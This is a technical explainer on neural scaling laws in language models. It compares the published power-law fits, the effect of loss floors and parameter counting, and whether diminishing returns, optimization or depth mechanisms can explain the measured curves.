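# Do diminishing returns from added depth or parameters explain neural scaling laws?

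## What the scaling curves show and what "logarithmic" means

Neural scaling laws describe how a neural network's error falls as it gets more parameters, training data or computation. In language models, the error falls slowly and smoothly as these inputs grow by several orders of magnitude. A formula with a few constants fits this decline well enough that laboratories use it to forecast a large model's performance from small ones, but the formula doesn't explain why the curves have this shape. Proposed explanations include the averaging of errors across similar layers, interference between crowded internal representations, the long tail of rare facts, the entropy of text, and the resources needed to approximate a smooth function. Informal accounts often simply attribute the shape to "diminishing returns" or "logarithmic returns" to size.

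Those two phrases describe different curves. Published exponents for model size also differ by a factor of four or more, and much of that spread comes from how researchers counted parameters and fitted their curves. These differences matter because any explanation of scaling laws has to reproduce the curve.

### Layers, parameters and loss

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width. The vector then passes through ℓ layers in sequence, where ℓ is the model's depth. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The other part, a feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model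 converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In the standard design, a layer of width m has four m by m matrices for attention and two m by 4m matrices for the feed-forward network. That makes 12m² parameters per layer and 12m²ℓ across ℓ layers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI study that made the subject famous, counts N this way and leaves out the embedding table, which stores a starting vector for each token in the vocabulary. The omission hardly matters for a model with 48 layers and width 1,600, where the formula gives about 1.5 billion parameters and a table for 50,257 tokens adds 80 million. But it excludes most of the parameters in a model with 2 layers and width 128, which has fewer than 400,000 by the formula and 6.4 million in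 the table.

Test loss measures how badly the model predicts text that was not in its training data. If the model gave the actual next token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p nats, and the test loss is the average over all tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats. A test loss of 2 nats is as uncertain as a choice among about seven equally likely tokens, since e² is about 7.4.

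One reason a single number N can serve as the horizontal axis is that shape matters little within wide limits. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 6 layers and width 4,288 came within 3 percent of the loss of the 48-layer model above, although it is eight times shallower. (Some later fits do give depth an exponent of its own.)

### The power law and its floor

The usual formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and ample data is

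L(N) = L₀ + A/N^a.

L₀ is the irreducible loss, which remains because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the reducible loss. A sets its scale, and the exponent a sets how fast it falls. Each tenfold increase in N multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−a), which leaves 10 percent of it when a = 1, 46 percent when a = 0.34, and 84 percent when a = 0.076. Returns diminish for any positive a, because the slope of the curve, −aA/N^(a+1), shrinks towards zero as N grows. Kaplan and colleagues likewise infer diminishing returns from the power laws.

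Their own fit has no floor. They trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters on a collection of web pages of about 23 billion tokens, close to the point where further training stopped helping, and obtained

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076.

Doubling the parameter count N multiplies the loss by 0.95. The large constant in the power law has no deeper meaning, since it depends on how the text is tokenized. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports no flattening at the upper end of the range it tested, but states that the trend must eventually level off because language has non-zero entropy.

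Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor in. Their study, known as "Chinchilla" after the 70-billion-parameter model that came out of it, used over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and counted the embedding table. With D for the number of training tokens, they found

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

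"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" interprets the constant 1.69 as the entropy of natural text, the N term as the extra loss of a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters, and the D term as the extra loss from training on finite data for a finite number of steps.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected the constants by refitting the same formula to 240 data points, recovered from the colours of dots in a published figure. The new fit gave a floor of 1.82, a size exponent of 0.348 and a data exponent of 0.366. The original confidence intervals were so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. Rounding in the published exponents explained part of the mismatch. The rest arose because the fitting code averaged errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the optimizer stop too early, as the original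 team confirmed. The size exponent changed only slightly, from 0.339 to 0.348, with a standard error of 0.02, while the floor and the data exponent changed considerably more.

### How 0.34 can look like 0.076

On axes that are both logarithmic, a power law without a floor is a straight line of slope −a. A floor bends the line. Differentiating the formula gives

d ln L / d ln N = −a × (L − L₀)/L,

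so the exponent one reads off the plot is the true exponent times the reducible share of the loss. Take the refitted constants with unlimited data. At 1 billion parameters the reducible loss is 0.36 out of 2.17 nats, about a sixth, and the apparent exponent is 0.057, against a true one of 0.348.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested the effect of dropping the floor from the fit, using six models from the open Pythia family, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Without the floor, the size exponent nearly halved and the mean squared error of the fit was almost ten times larger. They conclude that a correct log-log plot of total loss should be curved, and that the clean straight lines in the early literature are misleading.

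The other cause is how parameters are counted. This first came to light in a dispute over how large a model should be for a fixed amount of computation. The 2020 study found that the best size grows as the 0.73 power of compute, while the 2022 study found a power of 0.50, a large difference when a budget grows a thousandfold. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to how the embedding table is counted. If depth grows in proportion to width m, the number of non-embedding parameters N grows as m³ while the table grows only as m, so the total count is N plus a constant times the cube root of N. They estimated the constant at 47,491 from the list of Chinchilla models. Below about 10 million non-embedding parameters, the table contains more parameters than the rest of the model.

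They then generated artificial loss curves from the Chinchilla formula, using the 2020 study's model sizes and counting method, and recovered exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. In a check with five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, changing only the counting method moved the exponent from 0.49 to 0.74. Such choices also affect the exponent relating loss to compute. Chinchilla's constants imply that reducible loss falls as the 0.155 to 0.178 power of compute. When Pearce and Song left out the loss floor and the embeddings and used only small models, the exponent fell to between 0.066 and 0.069, not far from the 2020 study's 0.057.

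An apparent exponent for model size alone can be calculated from the same published constants by taking the refitted size term, counting parameters without embeddings, and ignoring the floor when reading off the slope. This exponent lies between 0.08 and 0.10 for models of 100,000 to 100 million parameters and drops to 0.055 at 1 billion. A single straight line from a thousand parameters to a billion has an exponent of 0.084, which is close to 0.076 and suggests that the two famous exponents may describe much the same behaviour. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different text and vocabularies, and the smallest models are far smaller than any in the Chinchilla data.

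Other work agrees that the handling of embeddings contributed to the discrepancy but disagrees about what else did. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 budget result on two datasets and found three causes: the uncounted computation in the last layer, the length of the warmup phase at the start of training, and optimizer settings that should have varied with model size. Barkeshli and colleagues recovered most of the discrepancy from counting alone, but their transformers had only two layers and read 100 tokens at a time, and they suspect that the training details matter more in deeper models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Chinchilla's estimates barely change between the plausible parameter counts. Additive or systematic errors in the count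 do shift the estimates, and leaving out an embedding table in small models is roughly that kind of error.

### How well the data fix the exponent

Newer measurements still include the floor, and most give size exponents near the Chinchilla value. Barkeshli and colleagues found exponents from 0.29 to 0.46 in their two-layer models, depending on the amount of data, with a mean of 0.35. A different scheme for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width gave about 0.5, a result they call preliminary. The exponent may therefore depend on training choices as well as on language.

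A team at Meta has questioned the formula itself. The Chinchilla form adds a size term to a data term, which implies that the benefit of extra parameters is the same however much data the model sees. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, examined two large grids of training runs and found that growing both together lowers the loss by more than the additive formula allows. They propose

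L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + L₀,

which reduces to the Chinchilla form when k = 1. Their fits gave k of about 0.41 on one grid and 0.31 on the other. On their own grid the error in predicting the largest runs fell from 5.2 percent to 0.7 percent; on the other grid that particular gain was marginal, although predictions for models that were larger, but not also trained on more data, improved threefold.

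With unlimited data, the coupled formula is again a power law with a floor, and its size exponent is α times k. Switching from the additive formula to the coupled one lowers that exponent from 0.27 to about 0.13 on the first grid and from 0.34 to about 0.23 on the second. The floor also drops, from 0.45 to 0.03 on the first and from 1.75 to 1.14 on the second. Videau and colleagues do not take the near-zero floor literally. None of their runs is large enough for the loss to flatten out, so the data determine the sum of the floor and a slowly falling term, but not the size of each. On the original Chinchilla measurements, the coupling is weak and the additive formula fits about as well.

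Even when researchers agree on the formula, the data can leave its constants poorly determined. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four sets of training runs from the literature, fitted the five-constant Chinchilla formula by the standard procedure, and then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute, the most extreme fits differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for a given loss. Some of this spread comes from poor optimization, since the standard fits had errors 2 to 180 percent above the achievable minimum. But on an artificial dataset, two fits within 1 percent of the best possible error still differed 75-fold. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 scaling-law papers, similarly found that differences in formula, training set-up and curve fitting can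 change a study's conclusions, and that papers often omit the details needed to check them.

The additive formula thus generally gives a size exponent around 0.3 to 0.35 on ordinary text, but this estimate is too imprecise to judge theories by the second decimal. A theory that predicts one third deserves only some credit for the match, because a better-fitting formula on newer data gives 0.13 or 0.23.

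### When a power law passes for a logarithm

The link between small exponents and logarithms takes one line. Since N^(−a) equals e^(−a ln N), expanding the exponential gives

N^(−a) = 1 − a ln N + (a ln N)²/2 − …

and when a ln N is small, N^(−a) ≈ 1 − a ln N. That is a logarithmic law: each tenfold increase in N subtracts the same amount, a ln 10, or about 2.3a.

The condition is easy to overlook. The natural logarithm of a billion is 20.7, so even with a = 0.076 the product a ln N is 1.6, which is not small, and the approximation gives a negative number. It becomes useful when one measures size relative to some reference model with N₁ parameters:

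(N/N₁)^(−a) ≈ 1 − a ln(N/N₁).

For a = 0.076, this approximation stays within 2 percent of the power law over a factor of ten on either side of N₁, a difference nobody would see on a noisy plot. For a = 0.348, it fails by N = 10N₁, where it gives 0.20 and the power law gives 0.45. So the loss looks logarithmic only if the exponent is small, and the most quoted small exponent comes from a fit without a loss floor.

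The table compares three curves. The 2020 column uses the formula of Kaplan and colleagues. The logarithm matches the first two values of that column, then falls by the same amount at each step. The last column is a refit that uses the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues with unlimited data. Because the text and tokens differ between the 2020 fit and the refit, the meaningful comparison is between the steps from one value to the next, not the levels.

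| Parameters | 2020 fit, no floor (nats) | True logarithm (nats) | 2024 refit, with floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.61 |
| 10^9 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 2.17 |
| 10^10 | 1.99 | 1.92 | 1.98 |
| 10^11 | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.89 |
| 10^15 | 0.83 | −0.35 | 1.82 |

In the 2020 column, the steps between the first four rows are 0.45, 0.38 and 0.32 nats, each 84 percent of the one before. The logarithm falls by 0.45 nats at every step and drops below zero somewhere above 10^14 parameters. This is impossible because probabilities can't exceed 1, so surprise can't be negative. With a floor, the steps shrink much faster, from 0.44 to 0.20 to 0.09 nats. All but the first two rows are above 1.5 billion parameters, where the 2020 measurements stopped, and by 10^15 parameters the numbers only illustrate the shapes of the formulas.

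Even within the measured range, the loss of language models does not follow a logarithm of N, though a logarithm can approximate it over a short enough stretch. A logarithmic law that matched the 2020 fit at a thousand and at a billion parameters would give a loss of 4.6 nats at a million, where the fit gives 4.0. Over six orders of magnitude, that gap is far too large to miss.

### Who says "logarithmic", and about what

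When people describe returns as logarithmic, they mostly mean quantities other than test loss, such as the percentage of exam questions a model answers correctly. People often plot these benchmark scores against compute on an axis where each step is a factor of ten, and a straight line on such a plot is by definition a logarithmic law. It can coexist with a power law in the loss. Under a power law, the logarithm of the reducible loss falls linearly with the logarithm of model size N, so any score that rises in proportion to that fall also rises linearly with log N, as factual recall roughly does. The line has to bend before the score reaches 100 percent.

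In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the phrase "logarithmic returns to compute" to describe a chart from OpenAI's release of its o1 model. The chart showed accuracy on a mathematics competition for strong high-school students rising in straight lines against the logarithm of the compute used for training and for answering. Ord points out that this also means equal gains in accuracy require exponentially more compute.

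The same year, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote more broadly in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. He listed these as chiefly training compute, data and the compute used in answering, and did not include parameters. The remark is about the economics of AI, and Altman goes on to argue that the value of each further step in intelligence rises so steeply that exponential spending remains worthwhile. The essay does not define a scale for intelligence, so the remark is hard to test, and it cannot settle the shape of a loss curve.

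Ord describes the trend in loss as a power law, defines accuracy as one divided by test loss, and inverts the 2020 exponents to find that compute must grow as the 20th power of accuracy and parameters as the 13th. By the 2020 formula, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. The arithmetic is right, but the formula omits the floor below which loss cannot fall. With the refitted constants, halving the reducible loss, the part above the floor, takes only about seven times as many parameters, while halving the total loss soon becomes impossible at any model size. Whether total or reducible loss better measures progress is debatable. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that distance from the floor would be more meaningful, because a small decrease in it might accompany a large gain in quality.

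Ord also observes that Chinchilla's curve of loss against compute bends on log-log axes, and concludes that its scaling is worse than a power law. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed curvature too and left it for later work. Ord's conclusion is true of total loss, but a floor on the loss bends the curve this way, so the bend alone is not evidence that the reducible loss has stopped following a power law.

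## What diminishing returns alone can and cannot explain

In an essay for Forethought, Ord points out that halving the test loss on one of the 2020 curves, from 6 to 3, takes a million times more compute, and calls this "extreme diminishing returns". Ord uses the phrase to describe a curve, but people also use it as an explanation, saying that the loss falls slowly because returns to size diminish. That explanation works only if there is a reason why returns diminish and that reason produces the particular curve researchers measure.

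There is a respectable argument for the first part. Suppose a task breaks up into many separate improvements, each of which costs one unit of size and lowers the loss by a fixed amount. A learner that uses its parameters well takes the largest improvement first, then the next largest, and so on. Call these gains g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on, in decreasing order. The reducible loss after N units is the sum of the gains the learner has not yet taken:

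R(N) = g_(N+1) + g_(N+2) + g_(N+3) + …

Each further unit then improves performance less than the one before. The argument doesn't depend on any facts about transformers, text or training, which counts in its favour because similar curves appear for images, video and mathematics as well as language.

### A falling curve of no particular shape

The argument from diminishing returns is too general to determine a particular curve, because it fits every curve that flattens as it falls to zero. For any such curve, we can define the k-th gain as the drop between size k − 1 and size k. These gains are already in decreasing order, so a learner that takes the largest first will trace exactly that curve.

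The table compares four such curves for the reducible loss. All of them start at 1 and halve over the first tenfold increase in size.

| Relative size | Exponential | Inverse (1/N) | Power law | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10^−34 | 0.009 | 0.13 | −0.50 |
| 10,000 | effectively 0 | 0.0009 | 0.06 | −1.00 |
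| The k-th gain shrinks as | r^k, with r below 1 | 1/k² | 1/k^1.3 | 1/k |

Returns diminish in all four columns. Over the first tenfold increase, the curves never differ by more than 0.14, so they might be hard to tell apart in noisy data. At a hundred times the starting size, the exponential is 1/500 of the power law, and the logarithm has reached zero, where it has to stop. The power-law column has an exponent of 0.30, close to the measured values of 0.3 to 0.35. The columns differ in how fast the gains shrink, shown in the last row, and the largest-first argument doesn't specify that speed.

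Using each parameter optimally does not by itself determine the shape of the error curve. In 1938, S. N. Bernstein studied the approximation of continuous functions by polynomials, where a higher degree means more adjustable coefficients. The best possible error was already known to tend to zero as the degree rises. Bernstein proved that for every sequence of positive numbers that never increases and tends to zero, some continuous function has exactly those numbers as its best errors. *Extensions of Bernstein's Lethargy Theorem* (Aksoy, 2018) surveys later versions for much more general spaces. The errors can stay almost constant for a thousand steps and then drop, so optimal use does not guarantee diminishing returns either. The largest-first argument gets diminishing returns by assuming that the improvements are separate and that none of them helps only after several others have been made.

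Learning theory has a similar result for data. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, 2020) considers a learner choosing among a fixed class of rules, one of which is correct. As examples accumulate, the error rate falls in one of only three ways, depending on the class: exponentially, in inverse proportion to the number of examples, or arbitrarily slowly. None of these is a power law with an exponent of 0.3.

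### How a mixture of exponentials makes a power law

A power law requires a further assumption about how widely the improvements differ in difficulty. Suppose each component of the loss decays as e^(−N/τ), where N is the number of parameters and τ is a characteristic size specific to that component. A component with a τ of 1 million is 63 percent gone in a model with 1 million parameters and almost entirely gone at 10 million. If every component had the same τ, the whole loss would fall exponentially rather than as a power law.

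Now let the characteristic sizes vary, with the amount of loss at size τ proportional to τ^(−1−a) for all τ above some smallest value τ₀. The total is

R(N) = C ∫ τ^(−1−a) e^(−N/τ) dτ, with τ running from τ₀ to infinity.

Substituting x = N/τ gives

R(N) = C N^(−a) ∫ x^(a−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to N/τ₀.

Once N is much larger than τ₀, the remaining integral settles at a constant, Γ(a), and

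R(N) ≈ C Γ(a) N^(−a).

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, give this derivation with the number of layers in place of N. They offer it as a rough model of simplified transformers that picked up strong patterns in the data within a few layers but needed many more for weak ones. The mathematics is the same for any measure of size.

Components with τ far below N contribute almost no loss, while those with τ far above N still contribute almost all of their original loss. The remaining loss is therefore roughly the loss from components with τ above N. With a = 0.34, each tenfold band of characteristic sizes contains 46 percent as much loss as the band below it. Making the model ten times larger removes the loss from one band, which reduces the remaining loss to about 46 percent of its previous value.

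So the exponent of the curve is the exponent of the assumed spread. The derivation is useful, but it doesn't explain why the difficulties should be spread as a power law. Two possible explanations are the long tail of rare facts and the uneven variance of the data in different directions. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) observes that existing theories trace power laws in the loss to power laws in the data. It proposes an exception for training time, where the power law comes from the loss function and from softmax, the formula that converts a network's outputs into probabilities.

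A different spread gives a different curve, even when the learner takes the most valuable items first. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) shows this most clearly, for dataset size. It analyses a learner that memorizes labelled items and errs only on items it has not seen. If item i has probability θ_i, the expected error after n examples is the sum of θ_i(1 − θ_i)^n over all items, which is again a mixture of exponentials. When a finite number of items are equally common, the error falls exponentially. When frequencies follow Zipf's law, with the k-th most common item's frequency proportional to a negative power of k, the error follows a power law with an exponent below 1. When frequencies fall exponentially with k, the error falls as 1/n. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) derives much the same contrast for training time, with a logarithmic correction to the inverse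 law.

Even a limited spread of characteristic sizes can produce a convincing power law. One example is a loss made up of seven exponentials, with characteristic sizes of 1, 10, 100 and so on up to a million, each with 46 percent of the weight of the one before. As N rises from 1 to 10,000, successive tenfold increases leave 45, 45, 44 and 42 percent of the previous loss, which is very nearly a power law. The next two leave 36 and 22 percent, and then the loss collapses. *Some Aspects on Dynamics of Nonequilibrium Systems*, a work of statistical physics, reports the same pattern, with a power law over several factors of ten followed by an exponential cutoff set by the slowest component. Hutter saw it in a classification task on the first 20,469 words of a book. A power law fitted reasonably well at first, but the error later fell faster than the fit because a finite text has only finitely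 many different words.

Psychologists have met this problem in human learning. *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, a study of memory for the sense of balance, describes an earlier analysis of 475 people in 24 skill-learning experiments. An exponential fit more than 80 percent of the individual cases better than a power law did, but averaging the curves shifted the comparison towards the power law. Similarly, in the balance study's own data, the power law's error was on average 31 percent larger than the exponential's for individuals, but the difference was negligible in a single fit to all 921 data points. A language model's test loss is also an average, over a huge number of different predictions, so we can infer little from its smoothness about how any one of them improves.

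### What a true logarithm requires

A logarithmic curve requires a more specific assumption, because every doubling of size must reduce the loss by the same amount. In the mixture picture, this means that every tenfold range of characteristic sizes contributes equally to the loss, which is the limiting case a = 0. There must also be a largest characteristic size, since otherwise the total loss would be infinite. The curve is logarithmic only below that size.

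A combinatorial argument is one way to justify equal gains per doubling. Suppose a good solution consists of m parts, each chosen from b possibilities, and its value is proportional to m. There are b^m combinations to search, so a search of N steps reaches solutions with about ln N / ln b parts. With ten possibilities per part, a thousand steps are enough for three parts and a million for six. The value of the best solution found therefore grows as the logarithm of the number of steps.

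This derivation does give a true logarithm, but its author applies it to how much a plan improves with longer reasoning, not to parameters. It also depends heavily on the assumption that each extra part is worth the same. If larger combinations brought growing gains, returns could be better than logarithmic. To extend the argument to model size, someone would have to show that the number of parts a network can usefully combine grows as the logarithm of N, because a parameter is not a trial in a search and training doesn't work through the combinations one by one.

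### Cho's coin

The machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho (2020), in *Scaling laws of recovering Bernoulli*, suggested that scaling laws might follow from the loss function alone, whatever the network or the data. The argument uses a coin that lands heads with probability p. After N tosses, a fraction α have been heads, and a learner that takes α as its estimate has an expected loss on the next toss of

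L(N) = −p ln α − (1 − p) ln(1 − α).

Now toss the coin Δ more times, where Δ is much smaller than N, and let β be the fraction of heads among the new tosses. For small x, ln(1 + x) is close to x, and with this approximation Cho obtains

L(N) − L(N + Δ) ≈ (Δ/N) × [pβ/α + (1 − p)(1 − β)/(1 − α) − 1].

Cho focuses on the factor Δ/N and treats the bracket mainly as the sign of the change in loss. On that reading, the gain from one more toss is proportional to 1/N. The total gain would then grow logarithmically with N, as in the last column of the table, and the loss would eventually fall below the entropy of the coin, which is impossible.

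The bracket prevents this. On average, the new tosses contain a fraction p of heads, and setting β = p turns the bracket into

(α − p)² / (α(1 − α)),

which is zero when the estimate is exactly right. After N tosses the squared error (α − p)² averages p(1 − p)/N, so the bracket averages about 1/N and the gain is about Δ/N², a factor of N smaller than it looked. The approximation for ln(1 + x) also omits something of the same order: the new tosses are noisy, and their noise costs about Δ/(2N²). That leaves a net gain of Δ/(2N²), which is the rate at which 1/(2N) falls. The expected excess loss is therefore about 1/(2N), or 0.0005 nats after a thousand tosses and a tenth of that after ten thousand.

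This agrees with a known result in statistics, which van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025) restate in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*. For K possible outcomes and n observations, the best expected excess loss that a method can guarantee is close to (K − 1)/(2n), which is 1/(2n) for a coin. (The method has to add small fictitious counts, because raw frequencies give an infinite loss if an outcome has not yet appeared.) A logarithm does appear if the excess loss is added up over all the tosses, since the sum of 1/(2n) grows as half of ln n. But a trained model's test loss measures its average error per token at the end of training, not the total accumulated during training.

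The coin thus gives an inverse law. Hutter points out that practically any model with a fixed number of parameters, and more data than parameters, gives the same law if its loss is quadratic near the minimum, so the logarithm in the loss has little to do with it. An inverse law has an exponent of 1, and the exponents measured for dataset size are well below that, so no such model can account for them. Cho had warned of "leaps of faith" in the derivation and later added a note recommending Hutter's paper as the better account.

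Cho also extended the argument to model size. Let s be the number of digits a model has for storing its counts, so that it can keep track of at most N = e^s tosses. Adding δ digits multiplies N by e^δ, and

Δ/N = e^δ − 1,

which does not depend on s. By Cho's formula, each extra digit would bring the same gain however large the model already was. With the corrected excess loss of 1/(2N), the answer is ½e^(−s). Returns then do diminish, but the loss falls exponentially with size. Either version is far better than anything researchers observe.

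To match the observations more closely, Cho assumes that a model of size s can use only s^c tosses. With c = 2, the factor Δ/N becomes roughly 2δ/s, which again depends on size. In the corrected version the excess loss is ½s^(−c), so matching the measured exponent would require c = 0.34. A model ten times larger would then use only about twice as many tosses. Nothing about the coin supports limiting the tosses to s^c, and doing so assumes the power law instead of deriving it.

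Cho concluded that neural networks are far from optimal at compressing data, perhaps because of their architecture, the learning algorithm or regularization (techniques that restrain a network from fitting its training data too closely). This doesn't follow from the coin example. Extra digits for a single probability soon become almost worthless, whereas a language model has a vast number of different things to estimate and presumably uses most of its added parameters for new ones. How much those new quantities matter would then determine the scaling curve, and an example with only one quantity can't show that.

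### Does poor training waste capacity?

Before Cho suspected the learning algorithm, Dauphin and Bengio (2013) had argued in *Big Neural Networks Waste Capacity* that diminishing returns might come from a failure to train large networks properly. Earlier work had found that simple clustering kept benefiting from added capacity beyond the point where neural methods stopped improving, which suggested that the task itself was not the obstacle.

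Dauphin and Bengio trained networks with a single hidden layer on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet to recognize 1,000 kinds of object. The inputs were counts of 1,000 standard visual features, not raw pixels. The hidden layer had between 1,000 and 15,000 units, and training ran for 300 passes through the data. They then calculated the return on investment, the number of training errors removed per added unit. It fell by a factor of ten between 1,000 and 2,000 units.

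Dauphin and Bengio's baseline shows that their result is more than diminishing returns. An extra unit could always serve as a template for one misclassified training image, which would remove at least one error. Beyond 5,000 units, the trained networks removed fewer than one error per added unit. Better settings for the same units must therefore have existed, but gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter in the direction that most quickly lowers the error, had not found them. Dauphin and Bengio suspected that many interacting units make the error surface much steeper in some directions than in others, so that a single step size suits none of them well. They also mentioned local minima, points where every small change increases the error, as a possible cause.

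The evidence is good for these networks but narrow. The comparison concerns training error, and a template for one photograph is of little use on new photographs, although the researchers argued that training and test error converge when data are plentiful. They tried only two learning rates, used old-fashioned sigmoid units and did not try a better optimizer, so the experiment does not show that improved training would have removed the diminishing returns.

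*On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* (Pascanu, Dauphin, Ganguli and Bengio, 2014) argued that the main difficulty in high-dimensional optimization was saddle points, where the error surface curves up in some directions and down in others. The plateaus around them can slow training so much that they look like local minima. The paper proposed a method for escaping saddle points and gave preliminary evidence that it worked better.

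Modern language models allow a more direct test, because several optimizers now correct for uneven steepness. If poor training left capacity unused, a better optimizer should make a network behave like a larger one. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters in over 250 runs, and compared four newer optimizers with the standard one, AdamW. At a given number of training tokens, switching to a newer optimizer had the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by between 1.2 and 2.6, but the equivalent multiplier for parameters was between 0.95 and 1.02, which is practically no change.

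That counts against wasted capacity as the main explanation for language models, although Volkova and colleagues could not have detected an optimizer that changes the exponent itself. They assumed that all the optimizers share the same exponents, because separate fits were unstable. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fit separate curves and obtained size exponents of 0.156 for AdamW and 0.186 for Muon, one of the newer optimizers. The constants in such fits are too uncertain for a difference of 0.03 to mean much.

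The optimizer can change the exponent, at least in a simple model. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, studied networks of up to 5,000 units in which only the output weights learn, using artificial data whose variance falls off roughly as it does in language. After 2,000 steps of plain gradient descent, the size exponent was 0.12. Solving for the best weights directly raised it to 0.31, because gradient descent had underfit the weaker patterns in the data. It is not known whether the effect carries over to large language models, and Ramani and Jain cite evidence that newer optimizers' advantage shrinks as models grow. Even in their favourable case, better optimization made the power law steeper, but returns still diminished.

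## How an added layer can reduce error: three accounts

A transformer gains parameters by getting deeper or wider. Depth is simpler to analyse because each new layer repeats the same kind of operation. Theorists have three main accounts of what an added layer does. It may build more abstract features from those of earlier layers (composition), let the network follow a gradual transformation in smaller steps (refinement), or contribute one more noisy estimate to an average (ensemble averaging). *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares the three and derives how fast the loss should fall under refinement and averaging.

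### The residual connection

If h_(l−1) is the vector entering layer l, and f_l is the update that the layer computes and adds to it, then

h_l = h_(l−1) + f_l(h_(l−1)).

After ℓ layers, the result is the starting vector plus ℓ updates. This arrangement is called a residual connection. It comes from residual networks, which were built for image recognition and some of which have more than a thousand layers.

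Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, expanded the formula. With two layers it becomes

h_2 = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0)),

so information can pass through both layers, either one, or neither. A network with n such blocks has 2^n paths from input to output. To see how much the paths depend on each other, the researchers deleted parts of trained networks. In a 15-layer network without residual connections, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer residual network made of 54 blocks, deleting a single block usually made no noticeable difference. The error rose smoothly as they removed more blocks or shuffled their order, much as an ensemble, a group of models that average their predictions, gets gradually worse as it loses members. Most of the training signal also travelled along fairly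 short paths, 10 to 34 layers deep.

A related experiment replaced depth with parallel computation. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reports that a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block misclassified 6.42 percent of small test photographs. Two 110-layer networks with the same number of parameters misclassified 6.37 and 6.61 percent. An 8-layer version with 23 parallel functions did worse, at 7.37 percent, so some of the depth was still necessary.

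These results count against a strict chain in which every layer depends on the one before. They don't show that the layers are averaging, because a network that takes many small steps along a smooth path could also still work with one step removed.

### Composition and the depth threshold

In the composition account, early layers detect simple patterns and later layers combine them, so a deeper network can represent things that a shallower one can't. Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, calculated how much of this advantage a transformer of a given width can use.

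They measure capacity by separation rank, which is defined for a split of the input tokens into two halves. A function has rank 1 if it is a product of two functions, one for each half. It has rank R if R is the smallest number of such products that sum to it. A high rank means the output can depend on detailed combinations of tokens from both halves.

Attention raises this rank very quickly. Each layer uses its input three times, to decide which tokens are relevant to which (twice) and to supply the information it copies between them. The number of input positions that a single term combines therefore grows as (3^ℓ − 1)/2, which gives 1, 4, 13 and 40 for the first four depths. The logarithm of the rank grows roughly as 3^ℓ, so each new layer triples it. This continues until the vector is too narrow to hold the combinations, at a depth of

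ℓ = log₃ m.

Levine and colleagues proved that beyond that depth, the base-3 logarithm of the rank lies between about mℓ/2 and 2mℓ, so depth and width contribute in the same way. A thirteenth layer raises the logarithm by about 8 percent, whereas an early layer tripled it. Below that depth, a shallower network can match a deeper one only if its width grows as an exponential of an exponential of the ratio of their depths.

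The threshold is low, at about 6 layers for a width of 768 and 8.6 for 12,288, the width of OpenAI's GPT-3. Making the network 16 times wider raises the threshold by only two and a half layers.

The proofs apply to almost every setting of the weights, but only in a simplified transformer without softmax, normalization or the feed-forward nonlinearity. They show that beyond the threshold, a shallower, moderately wider network can have a higher separation rank. The claim that it can also reproduce the deeper network's function exactly is a conjecture. A higher separation rank doesn't guarantee a lower loss, since a network may be able to represent dependencies that the text doesn't contain or that the network doesn't learn in training.

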